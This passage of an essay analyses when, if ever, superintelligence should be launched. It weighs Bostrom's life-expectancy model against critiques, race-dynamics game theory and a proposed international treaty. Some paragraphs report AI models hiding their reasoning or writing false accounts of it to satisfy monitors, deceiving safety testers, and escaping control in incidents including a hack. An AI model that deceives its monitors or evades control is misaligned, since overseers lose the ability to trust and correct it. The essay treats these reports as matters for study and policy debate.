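A scientist who holds back for this reason is still making a choice, and if publication would have led to a vaccine, people may die because of that choice. The same is true of a government that waits for better evidence. Both can accept premise 2, and even premise 3, because they are claiming that waiting has better expected consequences. But they then have to estimate the harm the delay will do, and go ahead if it outweighs what they can hope to gain by waiting.

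## Weighing the development of powerful AI

Nick Bostrom has estimated the harm of delaying superintelligence. In his 2026 paper, he asks whether people alive today should want it launched, and when, given that it might kill them all.

Bostrom compares humanity's choice about building superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that critics sometimes make, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is unharmed, and he thinks nobody has that option here. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and the rest of us will die within decades. The patient may die on the operating table. Without the operation, her risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up, and she probably has only months to live. Whether she should have the operation depends on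 how dangerous it is, how much life she stands to gain, and whether a better surgeon will be available next year.

### Where the 97 percent comes from

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If the launch goes well, he supposes that new medicine will lower everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 percent. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

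(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The general formula also allows for a change in how good life is. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

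With equal quality of life, m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400, the threshold is again 97 percent. If superintelligence doesn't cure ageing and adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, the threshold falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would rise to 67 percent.

The 97 percent figure therefore depends on a forecast about medicine. It means only that launching a system, even one with a 90 percent chance of killing everybody, would give people more expected years of life than a permanent ban. It doesn't mean that anyone should launch such a system. As with any irreversible technology, waiting may be better than either launching now or banning it permanently.

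### When to operate

To find out how long to wait, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by a tenth each year, while each person has a 1-in-40 chance of dying in any year before the launch. If the launch is now, a person has a 50 percent chance of reaching the long life. If it is next year, she has a 97.5 percent chance of still being alive and then faces a 45 percent risk, so her chance is 0.975 × 0.55, or 53.6 percent.

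| Risk if launched today | Chance of surviving a launch now | Chance of surviving until a launch next year, and through it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.0% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 79.95% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 53.6% |

If the launch carries a 5 percent risk, waiting a year is a mistake, because it lowers that risk by only half a percentage point while 2.5 percent of people die during the wait. Waiting makes almost no difference if the risk is 20 percent, and is clearly better if it is 50 percent.

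We can repeat the comparison year after year until waiting stops helping. If p₀ is the risk today and *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls (about 0.105 for a fall of a tenth a year), Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. For a risk that starts at 50 percent, the formula gives these results:

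| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The delay is longest in the middle of the table, because a short wait is enough if safety research progresses very fast, and waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths if it hardly progresses at all. The right-hand column is more alarming because, with the risk falling by a tenth a year, the optimal launch in the model still has nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

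#### A pause at the end

Safety research will probably progress at an uneven rate. Before superintelligence exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study the system itself, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for the first weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then less and less as researchers run out of problems they know how to solve.

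This is Bostrom's case for a short pause between building the system and fully deploying it. If the finished system had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and three months of study would halve that risk, the pause would raise each person's chance of reaching the long life from 80 to about 89 percent. That figure accounts for the roughly 0.6 percent of people who would die during the pause, on his assumptions. If another year of work would then reduce the risk only from 10 to 9.5 percent, continuing the pause would lower each person's chance again.

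In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, it is even worth speeding up the work before the pause to reach the productive stage sooner. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The pause is most useful if test results can change the decision. In one version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with an 80 percent risk would pass all three of three tests less than 1 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent risk would pass them all about half the time. Such tests can therefore identify a very dangerous system, but they can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

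But this assumes that a dangerous system can't pass safety tests. Häggström argues that these tests become circular once a model can deceive its testers, because they can trust the results only if they already know that the model isn't deceiving them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of the companies' most advanced internal models have already hidden their reasoning, or written a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If the most dangerous systems are also the best at passing tests, a short pause could make people more confident without making them safer.

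### Testing the assumptions

Bostrom makes waiting look more harmful than it is, because his figure of 1 in 40 for the yearly risk of death is too high for short delays. People with an average of 40 years left don't die at a steady rate of 1 in 40 a year, since most of them are fairly young and will die late. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, in a world of about eight billion people, works out at roughly 1 in 130 a year. Using that rate lowers the risk at which waiting a year breaks even from 20 percent to about 7 percent. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth a year, it also lengthens the best delay from nine years to well over a decade.

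An average also doesn't show the conflict between young and old. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying this year, so if the risk from AI is falling by a tenth a year, she gains by waiting whenever that risk is above 0.7 percent. An older person with a 5 percent chance of dying this year gains by waiting only if the risk is above 34 percent. At any risk in between, waiting is better for her and worse for the older person. Bostrom accepts this, and argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off would favour an earlier launch, since the old and the sick have the least to lose and are least likely to survive a delay.

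One could answer that a person of 80 has already had a full life, while a 20-year-old hasn't. On that view, years beyond about 70 are worth little, and the best delays become much longer. Bostrom replies that we undervalue those years because old people today are often ill and lonely, which successful superintelligence would change. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life to spend the rest in excellent health.

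#### How soon the medicine would arrive

The model assumes that death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. Bostrom expects AI systems just short of superintelligence to save few lives at first, because new medicines need long clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. Some of that delay would presumably remain after a launch, since even a superintelligence might have to wait to see whether a treatment for ageing works in people.

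This matters less for the 97 percent threshold than one might expect. If the treatments took ten years to reach everyone, the threshold would fall only to about 96 percent. It matters more if medicine could extend people's lives without superintelligence, because then they could wait for it. In Bostrom's example, we become confident that other research will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Launching in 50 years might then be sensible, since most people alive today could still expect to be alive then. The same slow trials would delay these treatments too, which is a reason to speed up medical research now rather than assume that it will succeed.

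#### Counting years and counting people

Bostrom's simplest model treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Most people don't seem to value their lives this way. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. If we value a life at the square root of its length, the 97 percent threshold falls to 83 percent. Bostrom's more detailed models include a milder version of this adjustment, which lengthens the best delays without changing the overall conclusions.

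A footnote in his paper raises a harder problem. He says the risk could be defined more generally as the expected fraction of the population that the launch would kill. Suppose a launch is certain to kill 97 people in every 100 and gives each of the others 1,400 years. The average is 42 years per person, more than the 40 they would have had without it, so the launch is better under the simple model. Almost everyone would call this mass murder. Choosing the survivors by lottery would give everyone the same chance beforehand, but would hardly make the launch acceptable.

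A 97 percent chance of killing everyone has the same average, and in one way it is worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have children or remember the dead. Someone who rejects the first launch therefore needs a reason to accept the second. That reason can't be the number of years, which is all the simple model counts.

#### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which he calls a *person-affecting* perspective. On this view, the loss from extinction is the deaths of the eight billion people now alive. An *impersonal* perspective also counts people who may or may not come to exist, so the loss includes every later generation. In 2003, Bostrom argued that from an impersonal perspective, even a very long delay in developing technology could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. For example, if humanity could otherwise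 survive for ten million years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain 100,000 years on average, far more than the hundred years lost to a century's delay.

Even on the impersonal view, waiting forever would be a mistake, because something else might wipe us out in the meantime. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent, and the risk from AI starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. If all that matters is whether humanity survives to have a long future, the best delay is about 38 years. Bostrom's person-affecting model gives nine years. Switching between the two perspectives changes the answer far more than most of the refinements in his paper do.

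In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom analysed the person-affecting view and left the impersonal one for later, even though there may be no chance to return to it if someone follows the advice. Bostrom states this limit clearly and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but Häggström doubts that politicians and company heads will notice such qualifications.

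He also argues that Bostrom misrepresents people who are alive now, because many of them care about future generations. Bostrom discusses our concern only for other people who already exist, and concludes that it roughly cancels out because old people would wait for their grandchildren's sake and young people would hurry for their grandparents'. Concern for people not yet born doesn't cancel out, because they can't die while they wait.

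#### What the patient wants

A real surgeon asks for the patient's consent. Häggström thinks that if we asked ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, most would be astonished by the question and wouldn't accept even 1 percent. This is his guess, but it has some support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

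A defender of Bostrom could say that people haven't thought the matter through and would change their minds if they did. Häggström calls this paternalism, and he doesn't favour paternalism that takes a 95 percent risk of killing everyone to give people long lives. He thinks companies should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

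The omission weakens the surgery comparison. A heart patient may choose a dangerous operation because the life at risk is her own. An AI company would be risking the lives of eight billion people, including the healthy and those who had refused. Bostrom's calculations might persuade someone to accept the risk, but they don't entitle anyone to impose it on people who refuse.

#### If the operation always kills

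Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of a ban, think the risk is far higher than most of the figures above. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. Bostrom says one could equally maintain that if *nobody* builds it, everyone dies.

Both sides could use the same formula, despite their opposite-sounding slogans. If the risk is 99 percent and safety research makes no progress, the best choice in Bostrom's model is also never to launch, because 1 percent of a 1,400-year life expectancy is only 14 years. If the risk starts at 99 percent but falls by a tenth a year, the best choice is to wait about 16 years. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban with no fixed end, though Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They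 disagree with him mainly about how dangerous superintelligence is and how quickly anyone could make it safer, which life expectancy calculations can't settle.

### The Faust parameter

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson set a much lower limit. He said he might accept a probability as high as 2 percent of an existential catastrophe, one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future, in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this probability his "Faust parameter."

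Some readers took Aaronson's Faust parameter for his estimate of the danger. A Faust parameter is the risk that someone is willing to accept, whereas an estimate is a forecast of the risk. Confusingly, his forecast was also about 2 percent, for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. In *On being wrong about AI*, he jokes that he reached it by taking the geometric mean of 50 percent, which his most worried friends might consider sane, and 0.1 percent, which his other friends might. That gives √(0.5 × 0.001), or about 2.2 percent.

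Häggström defines the Faust parameter more broadly, as the highest risk of extinction at which someone would let AI development continue. This changes the bargain, because AI could cure diseases and make people rich without answering any of the greatest questions. But a company or a government would need this broader version. With eight billion people alive, a 2 percent risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, about as many as occur from all causes in two and a half years. So if superintelligence would otherwise end most deaths, it would be worth waiting two years, but not three, to remove that risk. Anyone who also counts future generations would wait much longer.

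Häggström warns against applying such a limit to one AI model at a time. Suppose each new model has a 2 percent chance of causing extinction, and companies accept that risk every time. The chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98³⁵, or about 49 percent, so extinction is slightly more likely than not, even though no company has exceeded its limit.

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which they might not be. If there is a 2 percent chance that today's methods always produce murderous AI and a 98 percent chance that they never do, the total risk is 2 percent however many models companies release, and each release that goes well is good evidence that the methods are safe. The risks are probably partly independent, since new models share methods with old ones but can also do things that the old ones couldn't. Still, somebody who would accept a 2 percent risk from all of AI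 development can't accept that much from the next model alone. Spread evenly over 35 independent releases, a total risk of 2 percent allows about 0.06 percent for each.

### What it means not to develop AI

Bostrom's model treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event. In practice, companies train an AI model, test it, use it themselves, perhaps sell it, and use it to help build the next one. They could stop at any of these stages, and the effects would differ depending on where they stopped.

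#### Not releasing it

In November 2026, Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than those they sold, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release the stronger models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said the models had been hard or impossible to control in tests. Some staff wanted to keep future models for internal use only, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

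If a company keeps a model internal, customers can't use it, but the company can still benefit from it or lose control of it. According to Mills, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. She also reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

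A company that holds back a finished model is pausing as Bostrom recommends if its researchers use the time to study the model and repair its faults. If they mainly use the model to build a more powerful successor, development is continuing where the public can't see it.

#### Not training the next one

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes two kinds of danger. *State hazard* comes from having a model of a given ability in use, and adds up month by month. *Step hazard* comes from training a more powerful model whose properties nobody knows yet. A company that pauses training removes the step hazard during the pause, but the state hazard continues. If it also stops safety research and uses all its computing power to serve customers, it can end the pause no better prepared than when it started.

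Gan studies a middle course, in which a company keeps developing AI but more slowly. A regulator promises to keep the chance of catastrophe below about 1 percent a month and to delay no stage of development by more than a year, because a rival might catch up in that time. Gan takes most of the figures from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In this scenario, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, and the chance of losing control along the way is 75 percent.

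To stay under the ceiling to the end, the company has to make its final model about 57 times less dangerous than it would be without safety research, which means halving the danger nearly six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all the company's computing power, safety research will take about 17 of the 30 months the company has for everything. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

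One plan is to do only safety research at first, then follow the original development path after a delay. The company's computing power grows fourfold each year, so after a year's delay it can match the original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use many of the rest for more safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for both promises to be kept under this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers lose about 13 percent of the value they would have got from AI over five years.

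That looks very worthwhile, even by Bostrom's standards, since only a small fraction of people would die during a year's delay. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is half as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator will have to break one of the promises.

#### One company stopping

A company that stops alone can't prevent others from continuing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A single American company has rivals much closer than that. This is the problem of replaceability again, and it is why AI companies often say stopping would achieve nothing.

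Bostrom still sees some value in a leading company using up its lead by pausing for extra safety work. Such a pause is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that leads now last only a few months. The company would therefore have time for the first and most productive part of the pause he describes, but perhaps not for the rest.

### Why companies and countries race

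In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that the threat of a worse disaster won't make rivals slow down if the disaster would harm them all equally. Suppose two rivals could each deploy a powerful AI system that has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the system works, whoever deployed it gains 100 points and the other gains nothing. If it causes a disaster, both lose 1,000 points.

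| What happens | Your expected score if a disaster costs 1,000 | Your expected score if it costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| You deploy first | −120 | −320 |
| Your rival deploys first | −200 | −400 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

If you expect your rival to deploy whenever you don't, you do better by going first. Making the disaster twice as bad doesn't change this, because it lowers your score by the same amount whether you go first or wait, so going first still leaves you 80 points better off. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases where rivals deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and this region grows as the disaster gets worse.

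Tan suggests that governments could make whoever deploys a dangerous system liable for the harm, or make the winner share the prize. If the winner had to give half of the 100 points to the loser, each would score −160 whoever went first, and neither would have a reason to hurry. Liability is less convincing, since nobody can collect damages after human extinction. Tan replies that it could still deter people, because the same faults might lead to a smaller disaster after which courts could still award damages.

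The bottom row of the table is the best for both sides, and Tan's argument works only if they can't reach it. Roussel and colleagues let them try. In their model, two states each choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be, how large the leader's advantage is, and how much the winner would gain:

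- If both states fear a catastrophe much more than defeat, each pauses whatever the other does.
- If both fear defeat more, they race, especially when they are nearly level.
- In between, each would pause if it could be sure that the other would too.
- If one is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium could be in a state's own interest, though they admit the conditions for one currently look limited. They see signs that governments and the public are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, which would make those conditions more common. But they model a pause as completely safe, and the November reports about internal models suggest it wouldn't be.

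#### Seeing the other side stop

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a model of two companies to study what would make such an agreement easier to reach.

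In the model, developing AI further raises a company's profits but might cause a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. Suppose another month of development would raise a company's future profits by 3 percent and has a 2 percent chance of ending them. The company will continue, whatever its rival does. Later, when a month's work carries a 4 percent risk, it would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too. If each company can immediately see whether the other has stopped, both will have stopped by the time the risk exceeds the gain in profits, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow.

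That reasoning fails if each company is slow to learn that the other has stopped. A company that stops may then be left behind for so long that both prefer to race forever, which makes disaster certain in the end. Both also race forever if each thinks the other is probably reckless and will never stop. When trust is moderate, being able to see more of what the other is doing can even do harm at first, because each company is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

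So Tan is right about rivals who will go ahead no matter what, but too pessimistic about rivals who would stop if they could see each other stop. Fudenberg and Koh's companies don't necessarily stop at a safe point, though, because they weigh the disaster only against their own profits and leave out the other eight billion people who might die.

### A global halt

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, have drafted a treaty that would let rivals check that the others had stopped. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country through incentives, sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt dangerous projects. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that many to train its R1 model. Runs above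 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking AI chips. Anyone with more than 16 H100s (a widely used AI chip), or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Because better methods can produce a more powerful model from the same amount of computing, the treaty would also ban some kinds of AI research. People could keep using existing AI, so forgoing superintelligence under this treaty wouldn't mean giving up AI.

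Scher and colleagues admit the treaty would have serious drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful technology, hurting the AI industry and financial markets, ending America's lead, risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors, and giving governments some ways to become more authoritarian. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist yet. They support it because they think the alternative is worse, and they call even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable.

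Bostrom lists several ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might think it was pointless and refuse to pause again when a pause would be useful. Work might move to secret or military projects. If chips and methods kept improving during the pause, AI might advance more suddenly when the pause ended. The treaty addresses some of these risks, since it covers research as well as training and has no exception for the military. But the more completely it prevents cheating, the harder it may be to end, because no country would be outside it to show the others what they were missing. Bostrom fears that a temporary halt could become a permanent ban, which would lose all the benefits of superintelligence.

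Scher and colleagues expect that the halt might have to last for decades. If it completely removed a 10 percent risk of extinction, it would save an expected 800 million of the people alive today, about as many as die from all causes in 13 years. If superintelligence would otherwise have prevented most ordinary deaths, a 30-year halt would lose more lives than it saved. At a 50 percent risk, the halt could last about 65 years before it lost more lives than it saved. Anyone who supports a halt of several decades to avoid a 10 percent risk therefore needs a further reason, such as the future generations that extinction would prevent, or the right of people alive now not to have a company risk their lives.
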